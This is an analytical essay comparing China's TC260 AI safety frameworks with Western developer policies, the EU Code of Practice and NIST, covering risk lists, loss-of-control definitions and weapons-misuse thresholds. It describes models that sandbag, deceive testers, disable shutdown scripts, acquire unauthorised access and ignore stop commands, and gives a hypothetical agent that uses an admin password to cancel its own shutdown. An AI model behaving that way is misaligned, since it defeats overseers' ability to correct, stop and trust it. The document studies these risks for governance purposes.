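| Plausible | A causal path leads from advanced AI to severe harm | Awakening of AI "self-awareness" |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Cognitive warfare |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | False information about individuals |
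| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021 | Information cocoons |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it has begun | Falling demand for traditional work |

Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). OpenAI says it reserves this framework for the most severe harms so that they get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers many lesser ones.

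OpenAI's list is short because its rules select for harm that is sudden or irreversible as well as severe. Mass unemployment could easily cost more than hundreds of billions of dollars, but the rules leave it out because it would build up over years and governments could respond with retraining or welfare payments.

Whether a developer tracks a risk can depend on how well the risk can be measured. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and plans further research on them. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons. The absence of a tracked category therefore does not prove that a developer considers the danger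 small.

Nuclear and radiological capability went to a second group, the "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The other four concern the model's own conduct:

- acting over long periods without human direction
- underperforming on purpose in tests
- surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources
- undermining the safeguards that people place on it

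Some of the risks OpenAI is still studying do no direct damage but could defeat the protections against all the others. They overlap heavily with the Framework 3.0 entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 lists such behaviour at once, while OpenAI studies it until it can measure it well enough to list.

Version 2 also dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked before. OpenAI argues that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Only the first reason is among the five criteria. The second concerns who should fix the problem rather than how dangerous it is. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the update's clearer categories and greater attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

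### The same company with a different list

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its obligations under the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The two documents cover many of the same models but use different categories.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
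|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 April 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Purpose | The company's own policy | Compliance with EU and Californian rules |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
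| Manipulation | Outside the framework | A category, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Nuclear weapons | A research category | Part of CBRN, but without test levels of its own |
| Self-improvement | A category of its own | Part of loss of control |

OpenAI added the manipulation category to the second text because the Code names it. Both texts come from the same US company, and its opinion of manipulation presumably did not change between them. In the second text, OpenAI still argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing beforehand. It does not yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, though it does so for the other three categories.

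That is hard to reconcile with the Code. For the four named risks, providers must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, though they may use different criteria for other systemic risks if graded levels do not suit the problem. OpenAI's public text contains no capability levels for manipulation, but the unredacted version it must give the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI adds a category to its own policy once it can measure the danger, whereas the Code sets the category first and requires the provider to find a way to measure it. The chapter's opening recitals support the Code's approach by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

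Another reason the European list resembles the developers' lists is that it draws on them. The Code's drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose the four risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes company safety policies as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The Code has since influenced developers too, as OpenAI's second document repeats its wording on cyber offence and CBRN almost exactly. The lists do agree, but they are not independent findings that the same four risks matter most.

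### OpenAI's announced rewrite

On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest cybersecurity level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave a similar account.

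Both articles date most of the framework to 2023. This is misleading about the categories, because the five criteria and the current division into tracked and research groups come from the 2025 version. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was also milder than the headlines. In it, the company promised to "evolve" the framework and said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework and go further.

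OpenAI has continued to use the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) placed the model at the highest cybersecurity level and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, although OpenAI had said in that version that it expected further updates before any model reached that level. In November, OpenAI gave a specialised security model the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

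The changes OpenAI has described so far concern procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out safety reviews at three stages: research, internal use and public release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed. By late November OpenAI had apparently published no new list of categories. If it publishes one, the research categories on autonomy and undermining safeguards are obvious candidates for promotion, since the break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of that kind.

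### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Its purpose has stayed narrow. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 as its voluntary framework against catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original policy as a promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Not every revision changed the substance of the policy. Version 3.2, for instance, allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic.

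Version 3.0 names four capabilities. The first two concern known chemical and biological weapons and new ones. The third is the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, which arises when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems and gives them access to sensitive assets. The fourth is the automation of research in fields where very fast progress could upset international security. Unlike OpenAI's list, Anthropic's has no general entry for cyberattacks.

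Anthropic's sabotage entry depends on a model's circumstances as well as its ability, because even a capable model can sabotage little if it isn't connected to anything important. This brings Anthropic closer than OpenAI to the Chinese entries on agents, which deal with permissions and tools.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, groups its categories by how the harm comes about. It lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse. It has a separate category for the acceleration of AI research, and it takes an exploratory approach to models that might use reasoning to evade human control. The company added manipulation that month, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own categories.

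All three companies look for severe harm from the most capable models, and all include biological weapons and automated AI research. They disagree over manipulation and cyberattacks. Their lists are short because they cover only catastrophic risks, but each company decides for itself what counts as catastrophic.

### Nation or type of document?

TC260's list has dozens of entries on everyday and social harms and only a few on catastrophe. Its difference from these policies may reflect purpose more than national outlook. A government committee that wants to guide a whole industry has reason to be complete, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs a few questions it can test. It is fairer to compare TC260's list with broad lists from outside China.

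NIST published its profile for generative AI, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2024, two months before Framework 1.0. The profile names 12 risks, including confabulation (its word for hallucination), harmful bias, data privacy, information security, intellectual property, environmental impacts, hateful content and the integration of components from other suppliers. Another entry covers people who trust a system too much or become emotionally entangled with it. Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons gets one entry, and Framework 1.0 also gives weapons of mass destruction one entry among many. Nearly all of the 12 risks have a counterpart in at least one version of the Chinese framework.

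The International AI Safety Report 2026, written under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is even closer in structure to the Chinese framework. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime, influence campaigns, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, and resembles the parts of TC260's application branch that deal with deliberate abuse. Malfunctions include unreliable output and so resemble the inherent branch. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves, and both have close counterparts in the secondary branch. Because researchers from many countries wrote the report, it is weaker evidence of specifically Western thinking than NIST's profile.

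"Systemic" also means something different in the international report than in the EU's AI Act. In the report, it describes wide effects on society that may come from the ordinary use of AI, while in the Act it describes large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Job losses are therefore a systemic risk in the report but not automatically one under the Act. A biological attack that a frontier model makes possible is a systemic risk under the Act but not in the report.

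Chinese institutions can also write a short list of risks when the purpose calls for one. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for frontier models. Like the Western developers, they concentrate on severe dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks, and they propose red lines that a model should not cross.

Together with OpenAI's two lists, this is fairly strong evidence that a document's purpose determines its length and much of its content. Purpose does not explain every difference, however. TC260's list includes political concerns, such as ideological security and foreign export controls, that are absent from NIST's 12 risks, even though the two documents have similar aims.

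Broad lists also differ in where they place loss of control. The international report puts it under malfunctions, beside unreliable output. NIST's profile has no separate entry for it. TC260 divides it between its inherent and secondary risk categories.

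## Loss of control: definitions compared

Every version of TC260's framework describes AI escaping human control, but the description has moved closer to behavior engineers can observe. The 2024 version described a future self-aware machine. By 2026, the list of risks also included models that cheat in tests and refuse to stop when told to. The Chinese definition is now much closer to the European one, although neither specifies how much control people must lose before the term applies.

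### The future scenario in 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 first described loss of control in Framework 1.0, in an entry on AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". It warned that a system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek "external power" and try to take control from people. None of the other 25 headings places its risk in the future.

As with 2.0, the official English is firmer than the Chinese. The English reads "there is a risk", but according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the drafters wrote only that they could not rule it out. Foreign readers noticed the clause quickly. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) singled it out two days after the framework appeared.

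The clause lists events without explaining how one leads to the next. The first event, acquiring outside resources, need not be alarming, since an agent does this when it rents a server on its user's instructions. TC260 did not specify whether the system would be acting without permission, or how anyone could tell that it had become self-aware.

In Framework 2.0, the scenario starts with a sudden and unexpected "leap" in machine intelligence, but the clause still does not specify a cause. The leap could come from a larger training run, a new algorithm or an AI that improves itself. Any such leap would be a problem for TC260's general approach of following trends closely and adjusting the rules as risks develop, because that approach works only if risks develop slowly enough for officials to react.

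The English translation makes the scenario more dramatic. In the bilingual text printed by CISS, the Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which suggests some distance from the idea, but the English heading drops them. The Chinese text lists self-awareness and the search for power side by side, whereas the English adds a causal link, in which the leap and its consequences "could drive AI to seek external power".

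Version 2.0 also added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. It calls for technical safeguards, value alignment (training a model to act in line with human values) and cooperation in governance to prevent any loss of control that could threaten human survival and development. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary, later published on the regulator's website, linked the principle to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

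### Present behaviour in 3.0

Framework 3.0 keeps the distant loss-of-control scenario among the secondary risks, but the definition changes more in its entry on unexpected model behaviour. There TC260 reuses the old phrase about autonomously acquiring outside resources, extends it to system permissions, and adds the condition that the model lacks authorisation, so an agent that rents a server with its user's approval is no longer covered.

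The motive also differs. The older clause describes a system that becomes self-aware and seeks power, while the 3.0 entry describes a model that breaks rules to complete a task or reach a goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a long calculation overnight, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to cancel a scheduled shutdown. This incident would have had no obvious place in 1.0, but in 3.0 it is a model defect, whether or not the agent is conscious.

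Western safety researchers have long argued that almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it needs resources to reach the goal and cannot reach it once shut down. TC260 describes behaviour that follows the same pattern, but does not state this as a general theory.

When TC260 listed uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, no particular engineer was responsible for it. The new classification treats it as a model defect, which the developer is responsible for and can look for before release. This also changes what people can use as evidence, because a test can show that a model hides its abilities, but no test of today's models can show that a future system will never become self-aware.

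Calling the behaviour a defect has a drawback, however. A test can confirm that a repair to ordinary software worked, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. In a boxed note beside the entry, TC260 cites reports of models that, to get a better result, deliberately lowered their performance after discovering they were being tested, or concealed what they had done. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. Without reliable tests, a developer cannot know whether the problems of control and interruption are solved.

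TC260 also rewrote the principle on loss of control. It now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control, then calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The reference to human survival has moved to the first principle, which in 1.0 mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

That passage closely follows a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi asked for the same four things in the same order. The drafters therefore had political backing for the principle, but its wording is weak evidence of their technical judgement. The entry on model behaviour is better evidence because it describes specific failures that engineers have reported.

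### The European definition

The EU's Code of Practice, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could happen because a model's aims differ from human intentions or values, or through deception, power-seeking, self-replication, self-improvement or resistance to having its goals changed. It could also result from a model reasoning about itself, or from its work on creating or improving other AI systems.

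TC260's entry defines the risk by what the model does. A model that lies to a tester fits the entry completely, even if its developer can still retrain it and switch it off. Under the Code, the lie is a possible source of loss of control, but people have not lost control yet.

A model might become practically impossible to shut down because too many hospitals and banks depend on it, even though it has never deceived anyone. The Chinese entry would not cover this case, but the European definition could, because the Code lists behaviours from which the risk "may" emerge and does not require any of them.

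The Code also separates what a model can do (capabilities, such as evading human oversight) from what it tends to do (propensities, such as power-seeking). This distinction helps developers choose safeguards. Limiting access to tools may be enough for a weak model with bad tendencies, but if a model could defeat those limits, the developer also needs good evidence about its tendencies. TC260 puts abilities and tendencies together in one sentence.

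Despite these differences, the boxed note in 3.0 and the Code are close in substance. The note covers controlling and interrupting a system, which matches directing it and shutting it down in the Code. The Code also covers modifying a model, which has no direct counterpart in the note. Both texts include the possibility that a model might deceive its testers, and the Code requires providers to minimise such deception, including "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance).

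Google DeepMind has also widened its definition. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) covered misuse and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the third version that September as an expansion of the company's risk domains. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Towards AGI* (2025), the third version also considers models that ignore users' attempts to stop them. The misalignment category therefore now includes open resistance as well as deception.

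The table compares the texts by element. The column for 3.0 covers its preface, principles and entry on model behaviour.

| Element | Framework 1.0 and 2.0 | Framework 3.0 | EU Code | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Not in the clause | Deceiving testers, hiding abilities | Possible source of loss of control | OpenAI studies deliberate underperformance; DeepMind covers deceptive alignment |
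| Resistance to shutdown | Not in the clause; 2.0 proposes ways to stop a system | Refusing instructions; disabled shutdown scripts in the boxed note | Part of the definition | DeepMind considers models that ignore attempts to stop them |
| Self-replication | Named | Not in the entry | Possible source | OpenAI research category |
| Self-improvement | Not named; 2.0 has a "leap" | Preface | Possible source | Automated AI research is a concern for all three companies |
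| Power-seeking | "External power" | Unauthorised permissions and resources | Possible source | OpenAI studies resource acquisition |
| Self-awareness | Named | Not in the entry | Only "self-reasoning" | No category of its own |
| Human decision authority | 2.0: people keep the final decision | AI always under human control | Level of oversight is a source of risk | OpenAI studies long periods of action without human direction |

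The texts agree most on deception and resistance to shutdown. The first Chinese clause included neither, so the agreement is recent and comes more from the new entry on model behaviour than from the old scenario.

The definitions differ most clearly on self-awareness. The Code's nearest term, self-reasoning, includes a model's ability to know whether someone is evaluating it. A tester can check for that ability without settling whether the model has any inner experience. TC260's boxed note describes the same ability in models that discover they are in a test. In effect, the 3.0 entry has replaced a philosophical criterion with an observable one, even though the same committee produced the phrase about self-awareness.

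### Self-improvement and automated AI research

The preface to 3.0 warns of recursive self-improvement, in which a better model helps build its successor, which is then better at building the next one.

Recursive improvement is much closer to Western thinking than the leap in Framework 2.0, because it is a process that people could measure as it happens rather than an unexplained event. TC260 also treats it as already under way, while 2.0 placed the leap in the future.

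The Western texts agree on the mechanism but do not all classify it the same way. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its definition of loss of control includes AI that improves itself or builds other systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI's own policy put automated AI research in a separate category from loss of control, although OpenAI's document for European compliance follows the Code.

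There is good reason to treat automated research separately from loss of control. A company could have a thousand AI systems doing research that obey every instruction and still produce new models faster than anyone can test them. The company could stop the work at any moment, but its safeguards would be out of date. TC260's preface combines the two concerns by referring to both the speed and the direction of progress.

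OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines self-improvement in testable terms. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, measured against 2024, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "Critical" level is that a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

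These measures are rough, and OpenAI has to judge its own productivity, but they are specific enough to be proved wrong. The Chinese warning is not, because the preface sets no level of acceleration and no method of measurement. Self-improvement also has no entry among the inherent risks or in the group on agents, where a developer would look for problems to test. The framework therefore doesn't specify when a Chinese laboratory that had automated most of its research should slow down.

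### Stopping a system and testing it

Framework 1.0 offered little protection against uncontrollable AI. The measures it listed for ethical risks began with filtering training data and verifying outputs, which might reduce discrimination but would probably not stop a system that copies itself.

By 2025 TC260 had more specific ideas. Sheehan and Singer quote proposals for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Presumably a circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when something passes a set limit, as on a stock exchange, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

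These measures are sensible, but they work only if the system does not interfere with them. The boxed note in 3.0 describes models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts and kept working. A stop button therefore has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as the computing centre's controls, rather than in software the model can edit. Shutting down one machine would also not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

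Leaving the final decision to people has a different weakness. It works well if an agent asks for approval once a day, before a large payment. If the agent asks five hundred times a day, the person in charge will probably start approving requests without reading them, and so lose control of the agent while still having formal authority over it.

Stop mechanisms are also under discussion in the US Congress, where OhmyNews lists "kill switches" among the proposed measures. The European Code, however, goes into more detail on finding dangerous behaviour beforehand. Providers must try to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it more computing time, better tools or further training. They must also test it under conditions that match how customers will use it. A model that seems harmless in a short conversation may behave differently as an agent with a day to work and access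 to a company's files.

The evaluation team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must also test the safeguards themselves and consider how far anyone has circumvented them. These rules address deception more directly than a stop button does, although written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. The Code's glossary mentions this problem when it refers to reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings".

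Chinese developers are also supposed to test for loss of control. The English text of 2.0 says they "will be required" to do so regularly, but the Chinese text that CISS prints beside it says only that developers regularly carry out tests. Since the framework is voluntary, the Chinese is more accurate. Neither version describes a test or specifies what result should worry the developer.

Officials have since explained how testing under 3.0 should work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told CCTV News that testers should adjust their methods as the technology changes. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. The outside bodies could help detect deception by using tests that are new to both the company and the model.

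Current practice still falls short of this plan. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from the regulator's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests are more basic than one for a model that deliberately hides its abilities. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

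The Chinese measures are most specific about how to respond once a system misbehaves, while the European measures are most specific about how to find out that it might. A developer needs both, because an operator who can stop a system still has to know when to do so. TC260's call for early warning in version 3.0 could connect the two, but the principle does not specify any warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) approaches the problem of identifying such signs through "indications and warning", a term from intelligence work for signs that come before an attack.

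### How much control must people lose?

The CISS glossary of December 2025 is the most detailed recent attempt in Chinese to clarify the concept of loss of control. Its broad definition covers both systems that do not work as people intended and systems that people can no longer correct. A subtype covers agents that leave their intended path and cause unpredictable physical consequences. The glossary ends with a diagram that shows control as a matter of degree.

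These distinctions expose a gap in the official texts. TC260's entry on model behaviour mostly concerns systems that do not work as intended, while the Code's definition concerns people losing the ability to correct them. Neither text places incidents on a scale, so an agent that once ignored a stop command for ten seconds and a system that nobody can switch off would both raise the issue of loss of control, although they call for different responses.

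CISS suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts in question.

The tests give different answers for an ordinary AI agent. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud costs, and the agent decides to delete an old database. The manager probably had overall control, because she set the task and provided the tools, but she lacked effective control because she did not order the deletion. Under the effective control test, nearly every useful agent is already outside human control, since people use agents to avoid ordering each step. The overall control test might miss an agent that does something dangerous while following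 its general task.

The European wording has a similar problem with "reliably". Some people would call a model reliable if it obeyed a shutdown command 999 times out of 1,000, but that rate would be far too low for a model that runs a power grid. The Code leaves providers to set their own criteria, which allows for such differences, but two companies could then classify the same result differently.

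Adding a minimum level of damage narrows the concept of loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI evades its creators and acquires resources to copy itself and gain power. It treats such an event as a possible catastrophe, with damage of at least billions of dollars, a scale taken partly from China's emergency plan for natural disasters. This minimum makes the worst cases easier to recognize but does not help with early signs, because a model that deceives its testers has usually caused no damage yet.

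According to the same paper, TC260's framework calls for consensus-based guidelines on catastrophic AI risks, which could provide more precise rules. Version 3.0 still includes this call. Until those guidelines exist, both sides can agree that loss of control is dangerous without agreeing on whether a particular incident qualifies.

### How seriously does Beijing take the risk?

Some Chinese scholars see the framework as proof that extreme risks have entered official thinking. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that one of the most important changes in version 2.0 was to bring existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer quote his explanation. His examples include weapons of mass destruction as well as uncontrollable AI, so his point is broader than loss of control.

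Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further, calling version 2.0 a "major leap" because its aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, according to China Daily. His commentary appeared on the regulator's own website, so one would expect it to be favourable. Geopolitechs also doubts that China's lively academic debate on AI governance has much influence on policy.

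Statements by officials are stronger evidence. Besides Xi's speech, the Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Outlook India reports that on 1 September, two weeks before 3.0 came out, Wang Lihong of the cyberspace regulator called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their test environments. This specific concern matches the new entry and boxed note in the framework. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, presents such statements as signs that China is willing to cooperate. But a collection of encouraging quotations cannot show how China ranks this risk against its other priorities.

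Other evidence suggests that loss of control is a lower priority for Chinese policymakers than development and the control of political content. Outlook India describes them as generally treating AI as powerful but governable, to be contained through standards, regulation and state oversight. Sheehan and Singer found that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in rhetoric and practice, and they expected control of political content to remain the main concern of binding rules.

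The framework itself gives some support to this view. TC260 opens its principles by committing to give development and safety equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson repeats only the part about equal weight.

Chinese officials also worry about foreign models. The day before version 3.0 of the framework came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to the Straits Times. This concern is mainly about what other countries' technology could do to China, and a government could hold it without believing that AI might escape everyone's control.

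Sheehan and Singer suggest that the fear of losing control of AI is connected to the wish to control content, writing that AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast between American worry about technology escaping humans and Chinese worry about technology escaping the order of state and society. The contrast is too simple, because the 3.0 entry on deceptive models would make sense in any country. But it does explain why a party that cares most about political control could sincerely fear a model that refuses instructions.

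The most plausible reading is that Beijing takes the danger seriously and expects engineers and officials to manage it without slowing development much. The framework cannot show what would happen if they could not. If a regulator held back a leading Chinese model for resisting shutdown in a test, that would reveal more about Beijing's priorities than another speech or revision of the clause.

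## Chemical, biological, nuclear and missile misuse

The Chinese and Western documents agree more closely on weapons misuse than on loss of control. Both sets describe someone who wants to make a weapon of mass destruction, lacks the skills, and gets help from a model. They differ over which weapons to include, and over whether a developer should be concerned as soon as a model contains dangerous knowledge or only once it makes a person more able to do harm.

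### From dual-use items to weapons knowledge

China's framework has covered this risk since its first version, 1.0, in which TC260 listed the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" (goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses). TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covered cyber weapons. TC260 expected such misuse to harm national security, the economy and public health.

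The word "reduce" implies a comparison between the skill a task requires with AI and the skill it required before. Western developers call the difference uplift, so the first Chinese clause was already close to their thinking.

AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 instead explains how AI might spread this knowledge. According to Jiang's translation, developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and some systems add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to answer. Extremists or terrorists could exploit this to acquire know-how and even to design, manufacture and use the weapons. That would undermine existing control regimes and increase the danger to peace in every region.

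The clause therefore describes two ways a model could provide the knowledge. The model may have absorbed it in training, or it may contain very little of it and retrieve what is needed when someone asks. The developer can influence the first by choosing the training data. The second depends on which documents the finished system can access, which the customer often decides.

Sheehan and Singer say the clause may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training "inevitably incorporates dual-use knowledge". Jiang's translation is weaker, saying only that the datasets "may include" such knowledge. The difference matters because a careful developer could keep this knowledge out of the training data entirely if its inclusion is only possible, but not if it is inevitable.

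With the words "and even", Version 2.0 also moves from knowing how a weapon works to making one in half a sentence. A person with that knowledge still has to obtain materials, carry out difficult procedures and notice when something has gone wrong. Most of the Western research on the subject is about this gap between knowing and making.

TC260's Framework 3.0 covers autonomous cyber weapons in its new cybersecurity group. The entry on extracting sensitive information from a model's parameters deals with leaks of data and personal information, but people could extract weapons knowledge in the same way. The framework's principles also call for action against misuse and malicious use in general.

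Chinese researchers have continued to work on the terrorist scenario. In March 2026 CISS, the Tsinghua centre, published a report on how terrorist groups, international criminal gangs and other non-state actors might misuse frontier AI. The introduction opens with how large models are changing access to technical ability and professional knowledge. One chapter covers disagreements over how large the risk is, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain it together. The subject had come up a month earlier in Munich, in the centre's talks with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

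### Why missiles are on one list and radiological weapons on the other

The Chinese list has missiles where the Western abbreviation CBRN has radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

The Chinese drafters most likely borrowed their list from export control. China's 2020 Export Control Law emphasizes dual-use items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery, of which missiles are the most important. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep such weapons from non-state actors, likewise covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but not radiological weapons.

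Other parts of version 1.0 fit this explanation. TC260 told developers to comply with export controls when they provide models and algorithms abroad. It also called for better tracing of the "end use" of AI systems, to prevent their use in manufacturing weapons of mass destruction. Export officials likewise check who will receive a machine tool or a chemical and what it will be used for.

CBRN is at least as much a civil defence and emergency planning term. Radiological material belongs on the CBRN list because ambulance crews and hospitals have to prepare for it, even though a radiological device would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb.

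The two lists differ on a few cases. Using a model to improve the guidance of a conventionally armed missile would fall under the Chinese heading but not clearly under CBRN. Advice on dispersing radioactive material would fall under CBRN, but under the Chinese heading only if "nuclear" is read broadly. In Jiang's translation, the heading of the 2.0 clause includes missiles, but the explanation below it mentions only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

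Nobody seems to disagree deeply about this. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, describes an international report that combines the two lists by referring to misuse in "CBRN and missile domains". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 experts contributed. It came out through the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises.

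The difference matters even less in practice because developers focus on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI has moved nuclear and radiological capability to its research categories, and Anthropic's two weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### What a model has to do

The EU's Code of Practice defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing their potential impact, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Framework 1.0 has a close equivalent for lowering barriers, but not for increasing impact. A model that helped a trained chemist make a known weapon deadlier would clearly count under the Code, but it would be a doubtful case under the first Chinese clause because the chemist is already an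 expert.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

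Anthropic similarly distinguishes between existing and new weapons. A model reaches its CB-1 threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain existing weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons with the potential to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The people a model helps in this case might be a team with moderate resources and expert support.

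In version 2.0 of its framework, since replaced, Google DeepMind described the risk more broadly, covering models that assist in developing, preparing or carrying out a CBRN attack. A model reached the narrower threshold if it could give an actor with few resources significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. The company said that it had set its thresholds conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

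| Text | Weapons | Who gets help | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles, cyber | Non-experts | Greatly reduce the ability they need |
| Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | Extremists and terrorists | Give access to knowledge, which may lead to a weapon |
| EU Code | CBRN | Malicious actors; accidents also count | Significantly lower barriers or increase impact |
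| OpenAI, High | Known biological and chemical threats | Novices | Help meaningfully beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Mainly new biological threats | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enable the threat or complete the whole process |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Existing chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Help significantly |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | New chemical and biological weapons | For example, teams with expert support | Help significantly, with damage beyond past catastrophes |
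| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | CBRN | Actors with few resources | Help significantly, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |

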